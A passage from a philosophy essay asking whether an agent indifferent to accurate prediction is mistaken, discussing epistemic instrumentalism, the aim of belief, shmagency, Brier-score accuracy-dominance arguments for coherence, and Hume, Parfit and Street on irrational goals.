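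Willoughby objects that belonging to a group doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to pursue its goals. A member of a community with sexist aims, for example, has no reason to advance them. Dyke would have to say what is special about epistemic aims or require members to endorse their community's aims, but with that requirement the account would again fail to cover Kelly's indifferent people.

Grimm's own answer to his dilemma was also social. He proposed judging beliefs by how well they serve everybody's practical goals, and held that people are generally obliged to preserve whatever might be useful to others. For example, someone might one day need to know how much dust was on the desk. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* replies that this principle would make it wrong to crumple a sheet of paper, since someone might have wanted it smooth.

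Hannon and Woodard point out that people need true beliefs but can't discover everything alone, so they have to rely on what others tell them. This is risky because the truth is often hard to find and people are tempted to believe what they want to be true. Following the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, they argue that shared rules for forming beliefs reduce the risk. If you and I use the same rules, I can trust you to draw the conclusion I would have drawn from your evidence, without seeing the evidence myself.

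Communities therefore teach these rules, praise people who follow them and stop trusting those who don't. They can't excuse a person whenever breaking a rule would benefit him, because someone who believes whatever suits him is of little use to others as a source of information. In Hannon and Woodard's phrase, epistemic norms are "in force because they are enforced". Bernard Williams argued that truthfulness can serve its purpose in a society only if people come to value it for its own sake, and Hannon and Woodard think the same is true of respect for evidence. The usefulness of the norms would then explain why people don't experience them as means to an end.

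Shared rules are not enough, because a community of counter-inductors could coordinate perfectly and trust one another's testimony, yet still lose most of its bets. Hannon and Woodard say that the rules must generally lead to truth, and that communities should judge them by how useful they are. But the counter-inductors would judge usefulness by those same rules, as in the urn example.

Hannon and Woodard differ from Dyke mainly in that they don't claim a norm gives a reason to everyone it applies to. They use a distinction from Philippa Foot. A rule of etiquette applies to a rude guest who doesn't care about manners, since his hosts can correctly say he broke it, but it doesn't follow that he had any reason to keep it. Hannon and Woodard call such norms inescapable, and think epistemic norms are inescapable but don't automatically give reasons. On their view, Peter Railton's "anti-epistemologist",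 who rejects the value of truth and sees nothing good in following evidence, ought to follow his evidence but may have no reason to.

Derek Parfit held that we can't criticize people for failing to do what we believe they had no reason to do. Hannon and Woodard reply with Williams's example of a man who is nasty to his wife and whom no argument could move. They argue that we can condemn him without first establishing that he had a reason to be kinder. Criticism also expresses support for norms, and it may change someone who cares what others think of him.

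This is a good account of what criticism does, but Hannon and Woodard concede a great deal to the indifferent agent. Kelly's third premise was that people have *reason* to believe what their evidence supports, whatever they want. Hannon and Woodard explain why this premise seems true, but they reject it as stated. They expect exceptions to be very rare among humans, since nearly everyone wants to be trusted and depends on what others say.

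### Blame, and agents who live alone

Blame is a separate problem for versions of instrumentalism that base reasons for belief on the individual's own goals. People blame one another for believing badly, as when someone passes on a slander he never checked, and sometimes the blame seems warranted. Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, argues that most forms of instrumentalism have trouble explaining what entitles people to blame each other for this. If a man's reasons to follow the evidence come only from his own goals, then when he ignores it, he fails to get what he wants. His neighbors might think him foolish, as they might if he let his own tomatoes die, but it is unclear why they would be entitled to demand better of him.

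Instrumentalists could answer that other people's claims on what we believe come from morality, since a careless belief about a neighbor can hurt her. This answer covers slander, but not beliefs that harm nobody. Instrumentalists could also deny that anyone deserves blame for harmless beliefs, which seems right about motes of dust but more doubtful about a juror who decides on a hunch and happens to be correct. Social versions of instrumentalism can explain these claims more easily, because a community that depends on testimony has an interest in how its members form beliefs. But an interest in someone's conduct does not by itself create a right to it. A shopkeeper has an interest in whether people buy from him, but they don't wrong him by shopping elsewhere.

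The social versions explain much less about an agent outside every community. Suppose a castaway grew up alone on an island and has never met anyone. One morning she sees clear turtle tracks on the beach. She has no use for turtles, and she decides on a whim that no turtle came. If epistemic reasons come from the goals of an agent's group, she has none, because she has no group. If epistemic norms are in force because people enforce them, they are not in force on her island, where nobody relies on her testimony or could withdraw their trust. She still has practical reasons to follow her evidence about fresh water and storms, but Kelly set these ordinary reasons aside.

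Yet her belief about the turtle seems just as badly founded as it would if she had neighbors. Hannon and Woodard could reply that people who judge her this way are applying the rules of their own practice to someone who never joined it. An observer might fault the idle collector in the same way if it lived apart from all other agents. The collector would be at fault by the observer's standards, but it would have no reason to attend to that fault. Anyone who thinks the tracks themselves give the castaway a reason, as Kelly presumably would, has to look for the source of that reason outside her goals and those of any community.

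### What people say who have no theory

Kelly's argument depends on a judgment about cases, and the philosophers who make that judgment have usually spent years thinking about evidence. Müller and Díaz ran two studies to find out whether laypeople agree. In the first, each participant read one of three short stories modeled on cases from the literature. In one, Nancy has no desire to know Delaware's official beverage, which is irrelevant to her life. Her friend Brett, whom she knows to be very reliable, has become obsessed with Delaware. He grabs her by the shoulders and tells her that the beverage is milk.

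Müller and Díaz tested whether participants accepted what the stories stipulate about the agent's goals, and whether they agreed that the agent ought to believe what the evidence supports. They also tested the instrumentalists' explanations, without asking people to justify their answers. For example, if Dyke's account explains the judgment, people who say that Nancy ought to believe Brett should also tend to say that believing him would serve the aims of her group. The same test applies to explanations that appeal to the aims she should have, bad decisions she might make later, or other false beliefs she might form.

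Participants generally agreed with Kelly that the agent ought to believe, but many found it hard to accept the cases as Kelly constructed them. Some instrumentalist replies also fitted the answers well, particularly the normative reply, on which the goals that count are the ones the agent should have.

The agreement with Kelly is some evidence that his third premise isn't a product of philosophical training. The resistance to the set-up weakens that evidence, because a participant who suspects that Nancy will find some use for the fact, and says she ought to believe it, hasn't judged a case of complete indifference. The support for the normative reply is also ambiguous, because a correlation doesn't show which judgment came first. People may think that Nancy ought to believe Brett because she should care about the truth, or they may first decide that she ought to believe him and then conclude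 that she should care.

The word "ought" causes a further problem. Hannon and Woodard would agree that Nancy ought to believe Brett, since the norms of her community apply to her, but would add that she might still have no reason to. Kelly would say that she has a reason. Both views predict that ordinary people will say she ought to believe him, so that answer can't show which view is right.

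## Whether having beliefs commits an agent to accuracy

If Nancy has a reason to believe her friend about Delaware regardless of what she wants, the reason must come from something other than her goals. Many philosophers look for it in belief itself. They hold that aiming at truth is part of what makes a state of mind a belief, and they call truth the constitutive aim of belief. If they are right, Nancy is subject to a standard of accuracy simply because she has beliefs, and so is the idle stamp collector when it believes the rumor about auction prices.

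### Why nobody can believe at will

A woman standing in bright sunshine can say that it is raining, imagine it or put up an umbrella, but she can't simply start believing it, even if someone offers her a million dollars. Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that this differs from being unable to blush on command. A creature built differently might blush whenever it liked. According to *Descartes and the Voluntariness of Belief* (2002), Williams traced the inability to believe at will to the concept of belief, because beliefs aim at truth.

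Williams supposes that the woman succeeds. Someone who could acquire beliefs at will could acquire one whether or not it was true, and would know this. The woman would then have to regard her new state as something she took to be true, while knowing that she had produced it regardless of its truth. Williams thought nobody could do both in full consciousness, so she could not regard the state as one of her beliefs.

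But she might forget how she acquired the belief, for instance if the pill that produced it also erased her memory of the decision. Or she might go indoors, hear a reliable forecaster report rain over the whole city, and keep the belief even though she remembers how it began. The argument shows at most that people can't keep a belief while fully aware that only their own decision supports it. That limit may well apply to agents with no interest in truth, and it doesn't give them one, just as being unable to fly doesn't give a person the goal of staying on the ground.

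### What separates a belief from an assumption

J. David Velleman tried to say more exactly how belief aims at truth. He noted that people regard things as true in several ways. A lawyer assumes for the sake of argument that the witness is honest, and a child imagines that she is an elephant. Velleman called such states "acceptance" and asked what makes some of them beliefs.

One obvious way to distinguish belief from imagination is that people act on their beliefs. Velleman rejected this because he thought imagination could move people in the same way. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a handout from a philosophy course, discusses an example in which a child pretending to be an elephant wants a drink and stretches out her arm, as a trunk, toward a chair that she imagines is a pail of water. David Hume had described a similar case, in which a man hanging high up in an iron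 cage clings to the bars although he knows the cage is secure. Adults who imagine a bear on the table don't usually run away, but Velleman could explain this by saying that their belief that there is no bear counteracts the effect of imagining one.

Velleman distinguished belief from attitudes such as assumption by how it is regulated, meaning how it forms, changes and ends. The lawyer drops her assumption when it stops being useful in the argument. If she believed that the witness was honest, she would tend to drop the belief on finding evidence that he had lied. She might do this because she intended to accept only what was true. But most beliefs form without this intention, as when someone sees a cup on the table. Velleman therefore allowed that a part of the mind could regulate beliefs, provided that natural selection or education had shaped it to accept only truths. So the collector's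 beliefs could aim at truth even though the collector aims only at stamps.

The account has trouble with some unusual cases. A history student whose teacher tells him to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible will adjust what he imagines to fit the facts, but this doesn't make him believe it. Velleman could perhaps reply that the student is only forming mental pictures and doesn't regard anything as true. A harder case is a world that sprang into existence fifteen years ago, complete with inhabitants. Nothing shaped their minds to track the truth, so on this account they have no beliefs, even though they act and talk much as we do.

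The counter-inductor raises a similar difficulty. It responds to evidence about the urn, but usually in a way that leads it away from the truth. Velleman counted a biased attitude, such as an inflated view of one's own popularity, as a belief as long as some truth-seeking process also affected it. The counter-inductor correctly records which balls were drawn, so it presumably has beliefs about the past. It is unclear whether its forecasts are also beliefs, though it bets on them.

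Belief might have an aim other than truth. If beliefs aimed at practical success, Alexei's belief in his wife's fidelity would achieve its aim by saving his marriage. If they aimed only to fit how things appear, the woman in a simulation who predicts everything she observes would have beliefs that fully achieved their aim. Velleman answered that neither view explains why such beliefs are incorrect when they are false. This should persuade anyone who already thinks that false beliefs are incorrect however well they work, but a philosopher who values beliefs only for their usefulness could question that judgment.

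### From "Should I believe it?" to "Is it true?"

Suppose a dealer tells a buyer that only three copies of a stamp survive, and she asks herself whether to believe him. She will soon be asking whether that is true, and perhaps how often the dealer has been right before. Thinking about whether it would be pleasant to believe him doesn't seem to help her decide. Nishi Shah called this feature of belief "transparency". When people ask themselves whether to believe something, they recognize that the question "is settled by, and only by" the answer to whether it is true.

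Assumptions aren't transparent in this way. An insurer who is almost sure that a warehouse is safe may still assume that it will burn down, to work out what the fire would cost. Whether to make the assumption depends on the purpose of the calculation.

Shah and Velleman (2005) argue in *Doxastic Deliberation* that regulation by evidence can't explain the difference. A man who thinks his team will win mainly because he wants it to does believe that it will, so a belief need only be regulated by evidence to a fairly weak degree. But if belief required nothing more, the buyer could weigh the truth of the dealer's claim against the pleasure of believing him. Requiring stricter regulation would exclude pleasure from her deliberation, but it would also imply that the man doesn't believe his team will win.

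They conclude that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. When the buyer asks whether to *believe* the dealer, she already applies this standard to the possible belief, so all that matters is whether what he says is true. The man can still think wishfully about his team because he forms his belief without asking whether to form it.

Velleman once hoped to derive belief's standard of correctness from the way belief is regulated. He gave this up after Shah objected that how something is regulated need not determine how it ought to turn out. For example, a thermostat may reliably keep a nursery at 12°C, but this doesn't make 12°C the right temperature.

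Ralph Wedgwood (2002) takes "belief aims at truth" to mean that a belief is correct if and only if what the person believes is true. He treats the aim as a standard, since beliefs don't literally aim at anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* describes a wide range of other readings, from an intention of the believer to a function of the belief, while some philosophers think the slogan means very little. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that belief has any distinctive norms. He accepts that people sometimes ought to form one belief and not another, but thinks that every such "ought" comes from more general values, such as moral or personal ones.

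Transparency can also be disputed. *Does Truth Govern Belief?* (2005), a blog post on Shah's view, distinguishes reasons for believing something from reasons for the thing believed. The million dollars isn't evidence of rain, but it does seem to be a reason to hold the belief. A defender of transparency can reply that the money gives the woman a reason to *cause* the belief, for instance by taking a pill, but that she can't reach it by reasoning from the money. This is true of how people reason, but it doesn't rule out that the money counts in favor of the belief.

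Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019) argue in *The transparent failure of norms* that even if transparency is real, a standard of correctness may not explain it. One difficulty is that people can usually recognize a standard, such as a rule of etiquette, and still ask whether to follow it. If truth were a standard like this, the buyer should be able to recognize it and still consider believing the dealer anyway for the pleasure of it.

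A rival explanation is that people adopt the goal of answering correctly when they ask themselves whether to believe something. If that is right, they have the goal only while they are deliberating. The collector could hear the rumor and become certain without ever having it. An animal or machine with no concept of belief could also have beliefs without ever having the goal.

### What a belief is for and what its owner wants

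Thomas Kelly compared belief to the heart. A heart's function is to pump blood, but its owner need not have that goal. Hearts had this function even in people who had never heard that blood circulates. Likewise, the function of belief might be to represent the world accurately even if the believer has no such goal. The constitutive aim of belief therefore does not support the final-value claim, which is about what rational agents value.

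A defender could avoid the comparison by holding that believers themselves always intend to believe the truth. Everyone who forms a belief would then have a goal that evidence serves, so even an instrumentalist would have to admit that they have reason to follow the evidence. But it is implausible that people have this intention when they form beliefs simply by seeing or hearing something. Max believed his colleague even though he hoped not to find out what happened in the last episode.

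The other possibility is that the function of belief directly gives us a reason to be accurate. Flowerree, in *Epistemic Schmagency?*, argues against this by comparing beliefs with knives. A good knife is sharp, but someone using a knife to tap out a rhythm has no reason to sharpen it. A thing can also be excellent of its kind and still be bad, like a guillotine in perfect working order or a virus that adapts quickly. So even if a false belief is always defective as a belief, something more has to explain why the person who holds it has a reason to give it up.

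Shah and Velleman's standard also doesn't require a belief to be based on good evidence. If auction prices had doubled, the collector's belief that they had would be correct by this standard, even though it was based on a single rumor. If evidence is the best guide to truth, anyone trying to believe correctly should follow it. But the collector isn't trying to believe correctly about prices, and the standard doesn't imply that it should try.

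### Asking why one should believe

David Enoch (2006) made a more general objection to deriving reasons from the nature of an activity. His main target was Christine Korsgaard's theory that acting necessarily involves making oneself into a unified agent, and that the norms of morality and practical reason follow from this. Enoch imagined a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without that aim. The shmagent, when told that it doesn't count as an agent, replies that it is happy not to be one and asks why it should be. Persuading it would require a reason to be an agent, but the theory was supposed to explain where all reasons come from.

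Enoch mentioned that he thought the same about belief, and Flowerree develops the point. In Flowerree's example, Alex reads that people with inflated views of themselves and their prospects are happier and handle disappointment better, so she decides to view her own chances the same way. When someone objects that beliefs ought to be true, she answers that she would rather be a "schmeliever", whose belief-like states follow a norm of optimism. The evidence that such illusions help people is weaker than Alex supposes, but the question of why she should be a believer rather than a schmeliever makes sense even if the psychologists are wrong.

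A natural reply is that Alex can't ask the question without relying on ordinary beliefs. She has to believe that psychologists made these findings and that they apply to her, and she presumably wants a true answer about whether optimism will make her happier. If she became optimistic about everything, she would also be optimistic about how well her policy was working, and couldn't notice if it failed. Even a shmagent that wants to know whether it should have beliefs seems to want a belief about the answer.

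Some defenders add that the question has no meaning unless it appeals to some standard. They say a person must be an agent to ask what there is reason to do, just as a player must be in a game to castle. Flowerree thinks this defense works better for agency than for belief, because Alex's question about belief plainly makes sense and people face versions of it in ordinary life.

She therefore proposes to derive the norms of belief from the nature of agency. On her view, beliefs are part of an action as paint is part of a painting. For example, a man walking down the street is on his way to an auction only if he believes, or at least suspects, that there is one. An agent must represent how the world already is in order to change it, and must keep revising this representation as time passes.

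The two replies show that an agent can't replace all its beliefs with states that ignore the truth and still pursue goals or ask questions, so having goals creates some need for accuracy. But Alex can be accurate about bus timetables and medicine while greatly overrating the novel she is writing. The idle collector can likewise accurately represent everything that affects its stamps and stay certain about auction prices. An agent needs many accurate beliefs, but it doesn't follow that each of its beliefs has to be accurate.

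Enoch also denies that being unable to escape an activity gives anyone a reason to do it well. Flowerree illustrates this with Sam, who is clinically paranoid and thinks the postal service is spying on him. By the standard for paranoid thoughts, the more paranoid they are, the better. Even if Sam can never completely stop having them, he has no reason to make them more paranoid.

*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* replies that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. Flowerree similarly says that a driver who can't think why he is driving still ought to keep to the correct side of the road. This is a fair answer to the demand for a reason to be an agent. But the driver's reason seems to come largely from the danger of hitting someone, which matters whether or not the nature of driving requires him to care about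 it. Nancy's belief about Delaware involves no obvious comparable danger.

The standard claim is fairly defensible if "rightly assessed" has Sosa's sense, in which a correct assessment need not give the believer a reason to change. The collector's false belief is defective as a belief, just as a blunt knife is defective as a knife. Enoch's objection blocks the inference from this defect to a categorical reason, and the appeal to agency only partly justifies that inference.

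### Credences that come from preferences

Decision theorists usually identify credences by their role in choice. L. J. Savage gave the most famous version of this approach in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He showed how to derive an agent's credences from its preferences among acts, where each act has an outcome in every possible state of the world.

Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the collector thinks rain is tomorrow. She offers it a choice between two bets, each with a prize of ten stamps. The first wins if it rains, and the second wins if a ball drawn from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100 has a number up to 59. The collector prefers the bet on rain, but when she extends the winning numbers to 61, it prefers the urn. If the collector thinks every ball is equally likely to be drawn, its credence in rain is about 0.6. Because the prize is the same in both bets, the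 observer doesn't need to know how much the collector likes stamps.

The theorem requires the agent to rank any two acts, and to prefer *A* to *C* if it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*. When two acts have the same outcome in some states, its ranking of them must depend only on the other states. The common choices in Allais's lottery violate this condition. Given these and a few more technical conditions, there is exactly one set of credences, and essentially one utility function, on which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The credences are unique only if we also assume that a prize is equally valuable in every state. Without that assumption, the two agents choosing between salerooms can have the same preferences but different credences.

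An agent could satisfy all of Savage's conditions and still be almost certain every morning that it will snow in the Sahara. So on this conception of credence, having credences commits an agent to preferences that are orderly in a certain way, but not to accuracy. Savage's theorem also doesn't show that an agent ought to have orderly preferences.

### Losing whatever happens

Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. Someone who is coherent and has a credence of 0.6 in rain must have a credence of 0.4 in no rain, because exactly one of the two will happen. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that anyone concerned with accuracy has a reason to be coherent.

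Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. If it rains, her Brier scores for the two add up to (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two scores swap and the total is still 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a lower, more accurate total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. She can therefore tell that she could have been more accurate without knowing whether it will rain.

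Credences are accuracy-dominated, in the terms of *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, if some alternative would be closer to the truth no matter what the world is like. For the Brier score, every incoherent pair is dominated. If someone has a credence of *a* in rain and *b* in no rain, let *e* = *a* + *b* − 1, the amount by which they exceed 1. Subtracting half of this from each gives a coherent pair, and when it rains the improvement is

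$$\left[(1-a)^2+b^2\right]-\left[\left(1-a+\tfrac{e}{2}\right)^2+\left(b-\tfrac{e}{2}\right)^2\right]=\frac{e^2}{2}$$

The improvement is the same when it stays dry. In the example, *e* is 0.2, so the improvement is 0.02. If the credences add up to less than 1, *e* is negative and the same step raises them. A coherent pair is never dominated. An agent that holds one expects it to have a lower Brier score than any other pair, which would be impossible if some other pair did better in every case.

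| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Coherent credences can still be very inaccurate. Someone certain that it won't rain is coherent but gets the worst possible score when it rains. In the same case, incoherent credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.3 in no rain get a much better score of 0.10.

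Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed an older argument for coherence, based on betting, in the 1920s and 1930s. If the woman with two credences of 0.6 is willing to pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, she should be willing to pay the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her $1.20 and exactly one pays, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both her credences were 0.3, a bookie could buy the two tickets from her for 60 cents, and she would lose 40 cents when she paid out the dollar.

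The two arguments are closely related. If she deals instead with the dealer who picks prices at random, her average shortfall is half her Brier score. That is 26 cents on the two tickets with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, and 25 cents with 0.5 and 0.5. The guaranteed loss of 0.02 in accuracy therefore becomes a guaranteed average loss of one cent.

Neither argument clearly applies to an agent that cares about neither accuracy nor the stakes. The bookie can pay in stamps instead of dollars, so the betting argument applies to any agent that wants something another agent could take from it. But the idle collector has all the stamps it can use and never bets on the weather. The betting argument also assumes that an agent willing to buy each ticket separately will buy both, but the collector could notice that the two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar and refuse to buy the second at 60 cents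 after buying the first.

Some philosophers answer that the sure loss is only a sign that the agent's valuations are inconsistent. The two tickets together amount to a dollar, so someone who values them at $1.20 gives the same thing two different values, even if nobody ever offers them a bet. This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to lose money, but its defenders still have to show why the collector has a reason to remove an inconsistency that will never affect anything it wants.

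### Putting accuracy first

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends accuracy-first epistemology, which holds that accuracy is the only fundamental source of *epistemic* value, in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016). He combines this view with a principle from decision theory, roughly that it is irrational to choose an option when an undominated alternative would be better whatever happened. Given suitable measures of accuracy, they imply that incoherent credences are irrational.

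Because the value is epistemic, the argument doesn't require the agent to want it. Two credences of 0.6 are as epistemically irrational for the idle collector as for a meteorologist. This supports the standard claim for a whole set of credences, whereas Wedgwood's standard applied to one belief at a time. But the collector can ask why epistemic value should matter to it, as Alex asked why she should be a believer. The dominance argument doesn't answer this question, because it assumes that accuracy is what counts and shows which credences are defective on that assumption.

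What aiming at accuracy requires of an agent depends largely on how accuracy is measured. Suppose a ship will arrive on exactly one of three days, and we measure inaccuracy by adding up each credence's distance from the truth, which is 1 for the day the ship arrives and 0 for the others. Credences of 1/3 in each day have a total distance of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Credences of 0 in all three have a total distance of 1, whichever day the ship arrives. By this measure, an incoherent agent that is certain the ship won't arrive on any of the days does better in every case than a coherent one that divides its confidence equally.

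Joyce and Pettigrew restrict the argument to measures that meet certain conditions, which plain distance doesn't. Critics ask whether these conditions follow from the idea of accuracy or have coherence built into them. Levinstein argued that an agent that makes many choices can reject plain distance because it would lead to bad bets, but this is no longer an argument from accuracy alone. That argument would also give the collector no reason to prefer the Brier score for questions that will never affect its choices.

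Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson (2012) raised a problem about evidence. Suppose the woman with two credences of 0.6 knows that the chance of rain is 0.6, so her credence in rain is exactly right. Every pair of credences that would beat hers whether or not it rains has a credence in rain below 0.6, and the coherent pairs all put it between about 0.49 and 0.51. Her evidence rules out all of these pairs, and it isn't clear why credences she may not adopt should count against the ones she has.

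The sensible change is to keep 0.6 in rain and lower the other credence to 0.4. This has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48, which is better than 0.52, but it would score 0.72 on a dry day, so it doesn't dominate her current credences. Pettigrew can reply that accuracy explains this verdict too, since 0.6 and 0.4 have the best expected score of any pair, given the known chance of rain. This reply works well for known chances, but it is less clear that accuracy can account for all the other ways evidence supports a belief, as when the evidence is a letter about right-handed scissors.

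A further objection concerns credences that affect what they are about. *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief* points out that when beliefs tend to make themselves false, the most accurate ones available are often incoherent. For example, Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that he will is below 0.5. If her credence is exactly 0.5, he won't promote her, so she does best to combine it with a credence of 1 that he won't. Her total inaccuracy score is then 0.25 + 0 = 0.25, but her credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.5. Her best coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, which have a higher inaccuracy score of 0.50.

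By Joyce's argument, another pair of credences still dominates hers. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would score 0.125 instead of 0.25 if the boss passed her over, and 1.125 instead of 1.25 if he promoted her. But if she adopted them, he *would* promote her, and her score would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. The dominance argument compares the credences with the boss's decision held fixed, as Konek and Levinstein do when they assess Emily's belief about the child on the grass. An agent that wanted only a low score, and could choose its credences, would choose the incoherent pair over the coherent one.

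## Whether an agent indifferent to prediction is mistaken

In the example of Alice, whose boss would promote her only if she doubted that he would, her most accurate credences about the promotion are incoherent. Inaccuracy and incoherence are therefore different faults. Calling an agent "mistaken" can mean that it has either fault or some other one, and an agent indifferent to prediction may have one of these faults without the others.

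An agent may be mistaken because it holds a false belief, has a credence far from the truth, or chooses poor means to its ends. It may be incoherent, with beliefs or preferences that conflict with one another. It may ignore a categorical reason, which applies whatever the agent wants. Or its terminal goals may be defective, because it wants something it ought not to want or doesn't want something it ought to. Failing to *care* about accuracy despite a categorical reason to do so would count as a defective goal, so the category of ignored categorical reasons covers only reasons to believe one thing rather than another.

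An agent can easily be mistaken in one way and not in another. Patrick Bondy's doctoral thesis, *A Philosophical Examination of the Instrumental Conception of the Epistemic Rationality of Human Doxastic States* (2012), gives the example of Winston, who lives in a totalitarian society that punishes anyone who says its people aren't free. If he believed they weren't free, he would probably let it slip, so believing that they are free is an effective way to stay out of trouble, even though the belief is false and goes against his evidence.

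### Five agents

The stamp collector forecasts the auctions accurately, wins stamps with its bids, and has consistent preferences. It believes what its evidence supports, so it isn't ignoring any categorical reason to do so. The only remaining objection is that it ought to care about accuracy for its own sake.

If auction prices have stayed flat despite the rumor, the idle collector also has a false belief. The belief doesn't cause it to lose any stamps and need not conflict with its other beliefs, so it hasn't chosen poor means or become incoherent. But anyone who thinks evidence gives every believer a reason will say the idle collector is ignoring a reason it has.

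The second agent holds a belief that goes against its evidence, on a matter its goals depend on. Suppose a gardener wants only to save her 100 seedlings. On her evidence, the probability of frost tonight is 0.8, but she likes to think that spring has come, and her credence in frost is 0.1. A frost would kill all the seedlings if she left them uncovered, while covering them would crush 20. She leaves them uncovered because, given her credence, she expects to lose 10 that way, although on her evidence she should expect to lose 80.

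Her choice fits her credence, so she is coherent, but she has chosen poor means given her evidence. If the night stays mild and every seedling survives, her confidence will look justified, but she will have been lucky.

In one version of his story, Max's only goal is to believe that the character in his favorite series survived. The character died, so Max's belief is false, but holding it gives him exactly what he wants. He can also be coherent, because someone who believes that the character survived doesn't think this belief is false. He would have more trouble if he wanted to believe *something false* about the character. To know that he had succeeded, he would have to believe that the character had died, and then he would no longer simply believe that the character survived.

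A thermostat that turns on the heating below 18°C follows a fixed rule and has no beliefs. If its sensor sticks, it is broken, but it hasn't believed anything false or ignored any evidence. It doesn't act on expectations, so it isn't an agent in the usual sense of decision theory. Its indifference to prediction is beyond criticism only because it has no beliefs or goals.

Like the collector, the counter-inductor wants stamps, and its probabilities are coherent. But its forecasts are so inaccurate that it loses about nine bets in ten at the ordinary urn, which makes its method a poor way to get stamps.

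| Agent | False or inaccurate belief | Poor means | Incoherence | Ignores a categorical reason to believe | Defective terminal goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp collector at auction | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Idle collector after the rumor | Yes | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Gardener | If there is a frost | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Max | Yes | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
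| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No |
| Counter-inductor | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed |

Whether an agent's goals are defective is disputed for every agent that has goals, because none of them wants accuracy for its own sake. The dispute matters less for the gardener and the counter-inductor, because each has a goal that better beliefs would serve. Critics can warn these two that they will lose seedlings or stamps, but have no comparable warning for the idle collector or Max.

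### Whether a goal can be irrational

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He thought that reason is concerned with truth and falsehood, and that beliefs can be true or false because they represent the world, while desires do not represent anything. He therefore held that a preference could be unreasonable only if it depended on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person chose means that won't work. Even then, he thought, the fault strictly lies in the judgment that accompanies the preference.

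If Hume was right, the collector can't be mistaken in not caring about accuracy for its own sake. It may have no opinion about whether accuracy is valuable. If it believed that accuracy had no value of its own, that belief could be false, but the collector could correct it and still want only stamps.

Hume's exceptions do apply to indifference to accuracy as a means. Suppose the collector stops forecasting because it thinks the free deliveries can't fail, when they can. Its indifference then depends on a false belief, and it would start forecasting again if it learned the truth.

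Taken literally, though, Hume's two exceptions don't cover the gardener whose seedlings survive because there is no frost. To criticize her, a modern Humean has to add that people should choose means that are good *given their evidence*. The addition is sensible, but the Humean then has to explain why evidence has this role.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit challenges Hume with the example of a hedonist who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The hedonist has no false beliefs that could explain his indifference. He knows that an operation on Tuesday would hurt more than one on Wednesday, that he is the person it would hurt, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Yet he chooses the worse pain only because it falls on a Tuesday.

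In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared this attitude with the common bias toward the near future. People sometimes postpone an ordeal even though they know this will make it worse. Parfit thought the extra pain gives them a reason not to postpone it, and the delay itself gives them no reason to postpone it, because later pain hurts just as much and is still theirs.

Parfit discussed a theory on which what people have most reason to do depends on their present desires, and a critical version of it that leaves out irrational ones. He did not conclude that everyone must have the same goals, and even the critical version allows people to care more about those they love, or about succeeding at something they are trying to achieve, than about their own interests. On this theory, putting stamps before its own welfare would not be enough to make the collector irrational.

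The hedonist seems irrational partly because he draws an arbitrary line. A historian who wants accurate beliefs about every past event except those that happened on a Tuesday would resemble him more closely than the collector does. Whatever she values about accuracy on other events applies to Tuesday's events too. The collector values accuracy about any day's events only when it helps bring in stamps, so it draws no such line.

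Max is more like the historian, since he singles out one belief. But people single out one football team or one hobby without seeming irrational, so this doesn't clearly count against him.

A critic of the collector therefore has to argue that everyone has reason to care about accuracy, as they do about avoiding agony. Parfit thought pain was the clearest case for his view of reasons, and accuracy about dust motes must be one of the least clear. So one can consistently, and quite plausibly, think that the hedonist is irrational and the collector is not.

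### Strange but consistent agents

The philosopher Sharon Street argued that even the hedonist need not be irrational. Her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", agents with very strange values that fit together perfectly. One is a Caligula who enjoys torturing people and has no other values that conflict with this. Street holds that an agent's reasons for action depend on its own values, so she accepts that such agents need not be making any mistake.

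*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, explains how Street tries to make the hedonist seem less irrational. If his preferences changed every midnight, he would act against himself, arranging a painful operation on Monday for the next day and then trying to escape it on Tuesday. So she also considers a man called Indy, who doesn't mind Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. He feels it, but with the detachment of a monk on hot coals. It is strange to choose Tuesdays for operations because pain hardly troubles him then, but it doesn't seem irrational.

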